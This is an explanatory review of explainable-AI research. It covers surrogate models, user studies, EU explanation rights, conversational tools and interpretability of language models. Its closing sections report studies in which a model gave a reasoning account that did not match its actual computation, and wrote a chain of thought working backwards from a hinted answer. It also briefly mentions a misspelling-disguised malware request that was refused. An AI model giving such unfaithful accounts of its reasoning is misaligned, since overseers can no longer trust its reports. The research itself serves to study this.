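Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, propose dividing the field by purpose into BLUE and RED explanations. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses. BLUE explanations are for customers, patients and other users. They serve responsibility, law, trust and ethics, and should be easy to understand. RED explanations are for developers and auditors who research, explore and debug models. They should be faithful to the model and the data, and can be as complicated as a specialist can manage.

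Biecek and Samek think the field has neglected the RED side, which serves the people who build models. Reviewers often ask for user studies of a new method even when only developers will see its output, which makes advanced tools hard to publish. Testing a tool for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students could also give misleading results. Biecek and Samek suspect that many users don't want to decipher explanations at all, and they would put more effort into helping model builders.

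The division explains some of the confusion about surrogates, because a developer can use several crude ones to look for faults without believing any of them. The division works less well for the person affected by a decision. Biecek and Samek say a BLUE explanation should help her accept or challenge the decision, but their table of desired characteristics lists faithfulness only on the RED side. An applicant who uses a simple but unfaithful explanation to challenge a decision will dispute something the model didn't do. She also wants to question the model, as Biecek and Samek recommend in their title, and not just hear it justified.

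Their case for RED explanations assumes that specialists can read them. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same assumption about experts, and researchers have tested it.

### What data scientists did with the tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported the best-known test in 2020, in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then planted such problems in a dataset from the 1994 United States census, trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched eleven data scientists investigate. Five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. People can read a GAM directly, so it needs no surrogate.

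For one of the planted problems, the researchers had changed the ages of a tenth of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, as careless analysts sometimes do when values are missing. The models therefore predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38. Only four of the eleven participants showed any suspicion. One who used the GAM was not sure why 38 had such an effect, but said that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three names. On average, participants found about two and a half of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

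Several of them trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. Two others made little use of them because the tools didn't provide the explanations they had hoped for.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Each saw charts from one of the two tools, and for about half of them the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared as the most important. Participants who saw these false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations themselves. One justified a false chart by saying that education, marriage and race made "actual sense" as signs of a high income. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy, and the false charts did not significantly change that rating. More experienced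 participants over-trusted the tools less.

These results count against the claim that training protects people. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry about approximations that fail outside their domain, but the GAM's chart was an accurate picture of the GAM, and the spike at 38 was in the model. The participant mistook a flaw in the data for a fact about people, and stating a surrogate's limits would not have prevented that. The choice of tool still mattered, because participants who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found them less demanding.

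The study is from 2020, and its participants faced no consequences for a bad recommendation. The eleven the researchers observed rated themselves only moderately familiar with their tool. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial available. They were experts in machine learning, but not the kind Mittelstadt and colleagues have in mind, who know in depth where an approximation fails or have tested limits within which to use it.

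Subject-matter expertise has not proved a reliable safeguard either. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians used a biased model that came with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Medical training and explanations together were therefore not enough to prevent the fall in accuracy. The result does not show that the explanations did harm, since bad predictions could have lowered accuracy without them.

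Neither study compared experts and lay people on the same task, so neither can show how much more safely experts use explanations. Both show that a job title is poor evidence that someone knows a tool's limits. Before a lender gives its analysts a surrogate model, it should test whether they can say where the model fails, and it could give the same short test to anyone else who receives the model.

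### What the law asks for the person affected

European law partly settles whose purpose counts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had found the customer not creditworthy.

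The Court decided that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough. It said the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

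This is close to a request for an everyday explanation that is also true of the model. "You would have got the loan with an income of €40,000" fits the Court's suggestion well, while a list of a network's weights clearly does not. The lender's own two-input formula is less clear, because the Court objected to complex formulas and an applicant could follow this one with a worked example. A surrogate is harder to defend, because the lender did not apply it to anyone. A lender that used one would at least have to say so and state how wrong it could be about the applicant.

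Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, which include most systems that rate people's creditworthiness. If a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

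This requires an account of the institution as well as the model. From it, the applicant could learn whether the loan officer simply followed the score of 6 or also considered her employment history. No surrogate, feature attribution or counterfactual can show this, because the officer made that decision outside the model.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter, but Article 86 relies on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so an applicant may not be able to use Article 86 before then.

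### Steering by the choice of explanation

An organisation can follow these rules and still decide what the applicant hears. Suppose the lender expects complaints about how its model treats debt and would prefer her to think about her income. It can give her SHAP values with a comparison person who owes €20,000, as she does, and earns €50,000. That person scores 10, and the whole difference of 4 points goes to income:

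income: ½ × (6 − 10) + ½ × (6 − 10) = −4,

debt: ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 0.

If the lender instead compares her with her neighbour, who has the same income and owes €10,000, income gets 0 and debt gets −3. Both results are correct, but an applicant who sees only the first result has no reason to ask whether the lender weighs debt fairly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that an explainer might attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one, such as ethnicity. Nyrup and Robinson compare this to lying, which works only because people generally expect assertions to be truthful. A misleading explanation likewise benefits from the expectation that explanations are meant to inform.

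One protection is to let the recipient choose the comparison. The applicant could name the neighbour, herself last year or a typical successful borrower, and the lender would have to explain its decision by comparison with that case. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour this kind of exchange because it lets people argue about whether a decision was justified, which they treat as a separate question from how the model reached it. The exchange depends on interactive tools. They also want organisations to keep records that allow a later challenge, and to tell people why the organisation chose a particular domain for an approximation.

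### Certified systems instead of explanations

Afroogh and colleagues would stop giving end users after-the-fact explanations of black-box models. They propose that experts in each field test systems by agreed protocols, certify the ones that perform well and keep auditing them. Other people would rely on the certified systems because they trust the experts, just as patients take paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. Mattioli and Pelillo attribute a related argument about medicine to the philosopher Alex London, who thinks accuracy should come before explanation because doctors often succeed by relying on well-tested associations without knowing the causes.

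Afroogh and colleagues make a logical argument against explanations. Much like Rudin, they hold that a perfect surrogate would leave no black box to explain. If the surrogate is imperfect, they argue, people need a third model to explain how it relates to the original, then a fourth, and so on without end. That regress doesn't follow, because the applicant can already see from the loan surrogate's margin of error how the surrogate relates to the lender's model, without a third model.

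Their practical evidence is stronger. Besides the study of clinicians, they cite research in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones. Certification would also give some professional users what they ask for. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians who used it wanted to know which data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was designed to support. They did not want to interpret the cause of each case, because the treatment was the same regardless.

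A certificate does much less for someone who disputes a decision. Suppose the applicant's file shows a debt of €20,000 when she owes €10,000. The model works as certified and gives her a score of 6. The correct figure would have given her a 9, enough to get the loan. No test of the model's general performance would reveal the mistake. But if the lender told her that a debt of €13,300 would have been low enough, she would know something was wrong, because she owes less than that.

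The proposal includes networks in which experts can challenge a system's outputs, but it gives people like her no comparable role. The comparison with medicine is also weaker here, because drug trials test whether a medicine helps the people who take it, whereas a lender tests whether its model predicts repayment. An applicant wrongly refused a loan gains nothing from the model's average accuracy, and she may have little reason to trust experts whom the lender chose. Mattioli and Pelillo report that Christian Herzog makes a similar reply to London, arguing that trust needs justification and accountability as well as accuracy.

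Certification could still help her if it also covered the explanations. An independent body could check that a lender's counterfactuals come from the model it uses, and could require the lender either to choose a comparison person in advance or to let applicants choose one. This would make it harder for the lender to pick the true explanation least likely to provoke a complaint.

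## How domain experts can question a model

A credit analyst at the lender is better placed than the applicant to question the model, because she can run it as often as she likes and knows from experience which borrowers get into difficulty. Mittelstadt and colleagues have someone like her in mind when they call a surrogate a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. She can use it to ask and answer her own questions without help from the developers.

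### Questions a surrogate can answer

Suppose the analyst has the refused applicant's surrogate, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6. "What if" questions are the easiest. If the income were 3.5 and the debt 2, the surrogate would give 7, which is still a refusal.

She can also ask what would change the outcome. Approval requires a score of 8, so she sets the formula equal to 8 and solves for income:

income = 1 + 1.5 × debt.

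This line gives every combination of income and debt at which the surrogate switches from refusal to approval, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives only one. The true line for the lender's model is income = 8 / (4 − debt). The two lines cross at a debt of €20,000 and an income of €40,000, and again at a debt of about €13,300. Between those debts, the surrogate is slightly too strict. For a debt of €15,000, it requires an income of €32,500, when €32,000 is enough. Outside that range it is too lenient, and the gap grows quickly as debt rises above €20,000. For a debt of €30,000, the surrogate requires an income of €55,000, but the model requires €80,000.

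These comparisons also show her where the surrogate stops being reliable, which she could not have learned from its formula alone.

Her professional knowledge matters most when she asks whether a pattern makes sense. She expects debt to lower the score, and it does. But she would object that the model rejects anyone who owes €40,000, whatever they earn. The surrogate does not show this fault, because it would approve someone with that debt who earns €70,000.

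In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) recommend similar checks in science and engineering, where researchers can ask whether the patterns a network has learned are physically meaningful. In one example, researchers used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then used those structures to train an effective controller for the flow. If the learned patterns clash with expert knowledge, the analyst still has to investigate whether the model has a fault or the field has missed something.

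### A session on the loan model

The analyst now asks whether an extra €10,000 of income helps everyone equally. In the surrogate it does, because the score always rises by 2. She checks this by running the lender's model for three people who earn €30,000 and have different debts, then running it again with their incomes raised to €40,000.

| Debt | Score at income 3 | Score at income 4 | Gain in the model | Gain in the surrogate |
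|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | +2 | +2 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 | +2 |

The surrogate is right only for the person who owes €20,000. The effect of income depends on debt, which statisticians call an interaction between the two inputs.

The gains fall by 1 point for every €10,000 of debt, so she guesses that the gain is always 4 − debt. This rule predicts a gain of 1.5 at a debt of 2.5, and the model's score rises from 4.5 to 6. It also predicts that extra income will lower the score by 1 point at a debt of 5, and the score falls from −3 to −4. She then checks whether the starting income matters. At a debt of 1, increasing income from 6 to 7 raises the score from 18 to 21, the same gain of 3 as before. After twelve runs of the model, she has a rule that fits every result and a fault to report to the developers.

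The difference matters to borrowers. Suppose a man earns €30,000, owes €35,000 and asks how much he would need to earn to get a loan. An analyst who relied on the surrogate would tell him €62,500, but the true figure is €160,000.

### What a surrogate adds to direct queries

Every correct answer in that session came from the lender's model. The analyst didn't need a surrogate for a question about one borrower, because she could get the exact answer from the model itself.

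When she had a general question about the model, the surrogate gave her a claim to test. It implied that a given increase in income changes everyone's score by the same amount. She found that this was false, which led her to the interaction. Running the model itself produces only one score at a time, and it is hard to tell from a list of scores what to try next.

With only two inputs, she might have thought of the question anyway, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs that could interact. She could compare the model with a surrogate on a sample of past applicants and start with those for whom the two predictions differ most, instead of testing every pair. A surrogate is also useful to people who cannot run the model, if they know the surrogate's limits.

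*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) makes a related distinction for software that answers questions about models. Some tools run the model on a specified input, while others return an approximation that may be wrong. According to the paper, existing systems mostly describe both kinds of result as if they were equally reliable.

### What practitioners wanted

Few professionals want to do this algebra or write code for each question. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them already used explanation methods. Of the 26, 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation about an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Many wanted to question the model as they would ask a colleague about the reasons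 for a diagnosis.

The interviews recorded what these people wanted but did not test whether it would help them. They also suggest that professionals may not know the limits of their tools. All 26 had used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work, but only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

Seventeen of the domain experts wanted the system to choose the explanation method. This would save effort, but the methods suit different questions, so a user who leaves the choice to software may not notice which question the explanation addresses. Twenty-four wanted the system to state how accurate each explanation is, which is a safer request.

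### The TalkToModel trial

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind, built by several of the same researchers. A language model translates the user's question into a short program, ordinary software runs the program, and the result goes into a prepared sentence. For example, a user can ask what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel selects those patients, makes the change and runs the diabetes model again. In the model's new predictions, the share of these patients with diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

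For questions about which features matter, TalkToModel relies on LIME and SHAP. It runs LIME with four neighbourhood widths, runs SHAP as well, and picks the explanation with the highest value of

Σ over k of the average of | f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features) |.

Here f is the model, x is the patient, and k runs from 1 to half the number of features. The system makes small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest, and selects the explanation for which these changes alter the output most. The test is sensible, but it favours explanations that are accurate about small changes. A doctor who wants to know how a patient differs from a typical patient needs a different test.

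The researchers tested TalkToModel with 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning. Each answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular dashboard, where users click through charts. They answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right, compared with 74.7% and 66.1% with the dashboard. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Seventy-three per cent of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future.

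Thirteen people with graduate-level training in machine learning also took part. They made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it. One preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without its help.

The gains in accuracy are large, but participants were asked to look things up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to one patient's prediction. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that took several steps to answer there. The trial therefore shows that people find a system's answers more easily by asking for them than by using a dashboard. It did not test whether they could recognise a bad prediction or an unreliable explanation.

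The translation step can also fail. On test questions about credit, the best version wrote exactly the right program 63.5% of the time, and 44.6% when a question required a new combination of operations. During the trial, the system resolved all but six of more than 1,000 requests. But a wrong program may still run and give the user a clear answer to a different question from the one she asked.

### Assistants that write their own answers

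TalkToModel fills in prepared sentences, while newer assistants use a language model to write the answer too. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested one with 306 online workers, rather than lenders, who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant judged ten applicants unaided and could change each decision after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

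One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Two more groups used the same methods through a scripted conversation, and for one of them the conversation also drew on the reasons participants had given for their own decisions. The last group talked to an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The table shows how often, on average, participants relied on the right source when they and the AI system disagreed.

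| Group | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice | Switched to correct advice after a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% |
| Scripted conversation | 23% | 60% |
| Scripted, using participants' reasons | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% |

People gave up correct decisions more often when they had explanations of any kind. The GPT-4 group did so most often, significantly more than the dashboard group. Average accuracy was 62% to 67% in every group, with no significant difference, so the extra deference did not improve decisions. The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the features that mattered, although it spent the longest on the task.

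The study by He and colleagues has several weaknesses. They measured knowledge of the features against SHAP's ranking, which is only one possible ranking. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the other four groups. They write in their summary that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but their test found no significant improvement. Experienced lenders might also defend their judgements better than the online workers did.

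In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with experience of decision-making jobs to predict hourly bicycle rentals. They gave everyone the predictions and charts of a readable model, which they had deliberately weakened by training it on less data. Some of the charts showed implausible patterns, such as more rentals in strong wind, which gave participants a better chance of catching the model's mistakes. One group could also consult a fixed list of questions and answers, and the other could ask a language-model assistant with access to the model.

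When participants later made predictions without either kind of help, they were wrong by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They identified about a third of the ranges where the model went badly wrong, twice the rate expected from guessing. The two groups did equally well, and neither made much use of the help. Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the sample was so small that only a large difference between the groups would have shown up. Every participant saw the charts, so it is unclear how much of their performance came from the charts and how much from what they already knew about cycling in bad weather.

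Other results are more favourable to language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which Martens and other researchers had a language model turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the original outputs in 93% and 90% of cases. In objective tests, they also tended to understand the model much better when they read narratives instead of raw SHAP values.

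*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that when explanation charts came with text written by a language model, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. These ratings are weaker evidence, because people can feel that they understand a model when they don't. Even the objective gains are compatible with He and colleagues' results, because a good description can help people read a chart and also make them less willing to reject the advice that comes with it.

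### Whether conversation makes a model into an explanation

A conversation lets the recipient of an explanation choose the contrast and ask further questions. People expect both from everyday explanations, but a formula offers neither. Suppose the refused applicant asks a loan assistant why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour. The assistant could run the model with her income and his debt, get a score of 9 and reply, "Because you owe €10,000 more than he does." This reply is an everyday explanation that is also true of the model.

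The assistant could instead take its answer from her surrogate. It might then tell the man who owes €35,000 that another €10,000 of income would add 2 points to his score, when the true gain is half a point. The answer would sound just as natural, but it would only be a scientific model phrased as an everyday explanation, without the margin of error he would need to see that the figure could be wrong.

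A language model can also give reasons without consulting the lender's model or a surrogate. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates this with an invented clinic, where a doctor asks an assistant how its recommendation would change if only the result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, were different. A simple linear model would give a definite answer that she could check. The assistant replies that the answer depends on the overall picture. Its reasons are medically sensible, but no particular recommendation follows from them.

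Even experts may be unable to tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of written explanations for 50 patient episodes. They agreed no better than chance on which explanation was more faithful to the model, with a kappa of −0.06 (1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means the agreement expected by chance). The researchers say the task was hard because many pairs differed only slightly and because the language model's own medical knowledge could make an unfaithful explanation read well.

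Developers who ask experts to rate explanations can improve qualities other than fidelity to the model. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a language model began with a SHAP analysis of rice yields in 28 Japanese fields and refined its explanation over ten further rounds. Twelve crop scientists scored each version on seven qualities, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. The scores did not keep rising, and the researchers recommend stopping the refinement early. None of the seven qualities was fidelity to the yield model, so a version could score well and still describe the model wrongly.

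Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that explanations should sometimes put plausibility in context ahead of detail about the algorithm. Drawing on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI specialists, they propose systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" This is reasonable, because a nurse deciding whether to follow a recommended dose needs medical reasons, which SHAP values do not supply. But a language model can produce plausible medical reasons for a wrong dose as well as for a right one. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that designers must find ways to keep such explanations faithful.

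One safeguard is to check each of the assistant's answers against the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* proposes adding software that detects the assistant's unfaithful claims and removes them before the user sees the answer. In the loan example, the software would run the lender's model for the man who owes €35,000, find a gain of half a point and delete the claim that he would gain 2 points. If an assistant has no such check, the user should ask it for a definite prediction and test it on the model.

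### Testing an explanation in pathology

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope, and some now use neural networks to help. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) calls an explanation of such a network causally valid if the features it highlights influence the prediction and don't merely accompany it. A highlighted image does not establish this, so someone has to change the features and see whether the prediction changes. A group that included researchers from the Netherlands Cancer Institute tested an explanation this way.

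Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, define an explanation as a hypothesis, in ordinary language, that predicts what a model will do within a stated range of cases. They regard a highlighted image as only a measurement. They tested a published network that estimates the risk to patients with bowel cancer by dividing a slide into small square patches and combining information from them into a risk score. They used its developers' analyses to put together the explanation that the network gives higher scores to patches with abnormal, fast-growing tumour cells or with tumour spreading into fat, and lower scores to patches with more normal tissue or organised immune cells.

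To test this, they built a slide viewer that runs the network on any patch the user selects. The user finds a place where one kind of tissue borders another, then moves the patch slightly so that it takes in more of the second kind. They tried this for three parts of the explanation:

- **Healthy glands.** The explanation predicts a lower score, but the score rose as glands entered the patch. Schirris and colleagues often found very high scores for glands elsewhere too.
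- **Immune cells.** The explanation again predicts a lower score, and again the score rose. In many other places, patches with immune cells did get low scores, but not consistently.
- **Fat cells among tumour cells.** The explanation predicts a higher score, and the score rose from 6 to 11. Other places gave very similar results.

A pathologist can also use each test to answer a contrastive question, such as why the network scored one patch higher than the patch beside it. "Because it includes fat cells" is an everyday explanation. The general statement that fat cells raise a patch's score is a simplified model of the network. The same test therefore provides an answer about one patch and evidence for or against a rule about all patches.

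One weakness of the experiment as a test of causes is that a patch has a fixed size, so shifting it to include tissue on one side removes tissue on the other, which could also change the score. Schirris and colleagues also chose the locations by hand. That matters less for the glands and immune cells, because one clear exception is enough to refute a claim that a feature always lowers the score. It matters more for the fat cells, because no number of chosen examples can show that a pattern holds everywhere. Their slides about the work also list healthy glands, followed by two question marks, among the features that raise the score.

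They then looked for a way to compare whole explanations. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that can read images, describe 132 patches from 15 slides. GPT-4o then used each description and a given explanation to predict whether the network's score for that patch was high or low. They measured success on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. As a check, they included an absurd explanation about cows and camels, which got 0.55. The detailed explanation got only 0.62 overall, but 0.79 on the 29 patches with the most extreme scores.

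A much simpler explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did almost as well, with 0.62 on all the patches and 0.77 on the extreme ones. GPT-4o's mistakes in reading the images may have hidden a real difference between the two explanations, and 29 patches are too few to separate such close results. But the simpler explanation includes the claim about immune cells that failed in the slide viewer. So an explanation can predict a network's scores fairly well across many patches and still give a pathologist the wrong reason for the score of a particular patch.

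## Explanations of language models

The pathology researchers had to explain their network themselves, but a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, will explain itself if asked. Its reply has the form of an everyday explanation, since it answers one person's question in ordinary words. Researchers also build simplified copies of the model's inner workings. These are surrogates, but unlike LIME's they imitate the steps inside the model as well as its outputs. The model's own explanation of an answer can disagree with the one researchers get from a surrogate.

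### Two accounts of one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

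Their reconstruction shows the model adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, without carrying. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The
number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model's own account is short, answers the question and describes a method that gives 95. It would also do well on Zerilli's test for ascribed reasons, because anyone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answer to every sum the model gets right. But if the reconstruction is correct, the account doesn't describe how the model produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through the adjustment of its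 weights, so its explanation need not match its method.

### How researchers build the copy

The reconstruction is also a model, so how much we should trust it depends on how it was made. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

A language model of this type consists mainly of attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a large set of artificial replacements, called features, to imitate the blocks of neurons. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

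Training minimises

Σ over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty for having many active features,

where y is the output of the original block and ŷ is the features' imitation of it. LIME's formula has the same shape.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with the features and call the result a replacement model. In the best version, the most likely next word or fragment matched the original model's 50% of the time. That figure is for a small 18-layer model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test left out easy cases by using only text that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The features imitated the blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku less closely, with an average error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

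The copy differs from the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each piece of text they study. They record the original's attention patterns on that text and hold them fixed. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, so the outputs match exactly however bad the features are. A lender could similarly add a correction to any surrogate to make its output match the original model's for one applicant, without knowing what the correction represented. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to the kind of approximation used for the loan surrogate.

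With attention fixed, the influences between features simply add up. The total input to a feature t is

hₜ = Σ over s of aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is how active an earlier node s is and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The researchers draw these influences as a graph and delete the weak ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Finally, they label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones together by hand.

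The addition graph also contains features that work like entries in a table, such as "6 + 9". The formula shows why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Each number makes its own contribution to a feature's input, so for any feature that reads the two numbers directly,

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4).

Suppose each number in a sum contributes separately to a feature's input, and the feature is active whenever that input is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two sums have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature will respond to a sum that isn't 5. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

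### Testing the copy on the original

Ameisen and colleagues test whether the original model works as the graph indicates. They reverse the contribution of a group of features to that model's calculation and see what changes.

Reversing the "ends in 6" feature made the model confidently answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, although by the same reasoning it should have produced 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Reversing the features for the rough size of either input disturbed the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

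The answer of 98 is weak evidence that the model didn't carry the 1, because carrying also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Better evidence is that the size path stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the last digits add up to more than 9, so disrupting the last digits should also disrupt the tens.

Across many features, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, which is good but far from exact. When the researchers made the same change to the local copy and to the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. They also usually tried a change at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a graph easier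 to confirm. The tests support the broad outline of the account of addition much better than they support any single connection in it.

### Idealisations and gaps

Several parts of the reconstruction are idealisations. Assuming that only a few features matter at a time, deleting weak influences and grouping features under one label all keep the graph readable. Letting features pass information directly to any later layer also shortens the graph. In a design where each feature acts on a single layer, a question about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The usual design merges them into one step. If the original model does repeat the step, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

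Holding attention fixed is a riskier idealisation than assuming zero attraction between molecules in the ideal gas law, because readers can't infer that what it leaves out hardly matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three dates. It chose B, 1945, but the graph showed little more than that the model had marked B as correct. How the model recognised the correct date depended on which parts of the prompt its attention layers drew on, and the method doesn't explain that.

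Error nodes record how much the features have missed. They simplify nothing, so they aren't idealisations. Sometimes they cover the part that matters to the explanation. In one test, someone used misspellings and odd capital letters to disguise a request for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

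Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and say their published examples are successes. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers in explainable AI rarely described the limits of their approximations. The two Anthropic papers describe theirs at length, but nobody can tell in advance whether the method will give satisfying insight for a new text, and a reader who sees only the diagram of the two paths won't learn of these limits.

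### How far stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

The model answered before it described how it had added the numbers, so the description cannot have caused the answer. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help cause the answer, because the model reads it while producing the rest of its output. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

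One way to test whether a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer is to ask a question twice, once with a hint at an answer and once without. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the chain of thought, the chain of thought has left out a cause of the answer. This is much like testing a counterfactual explanation, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

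Lindsey and colleagues combined such a hint with their reconstruction. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those answers. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model found 8 and reached the correct answer whatever they suggested. So the same model can write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and a very similar-looking but unfaithful one for another.

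*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut short the chain of thought of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into a step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The paper concludes from such work that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the reasoning is structured.

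Models trained to reason at length seem to be more faithful. According to *Lie to Me*, a study of QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The study used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and one set of exam questions. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result may not hold for their successors. Another study found that a model's private draft of its reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users.

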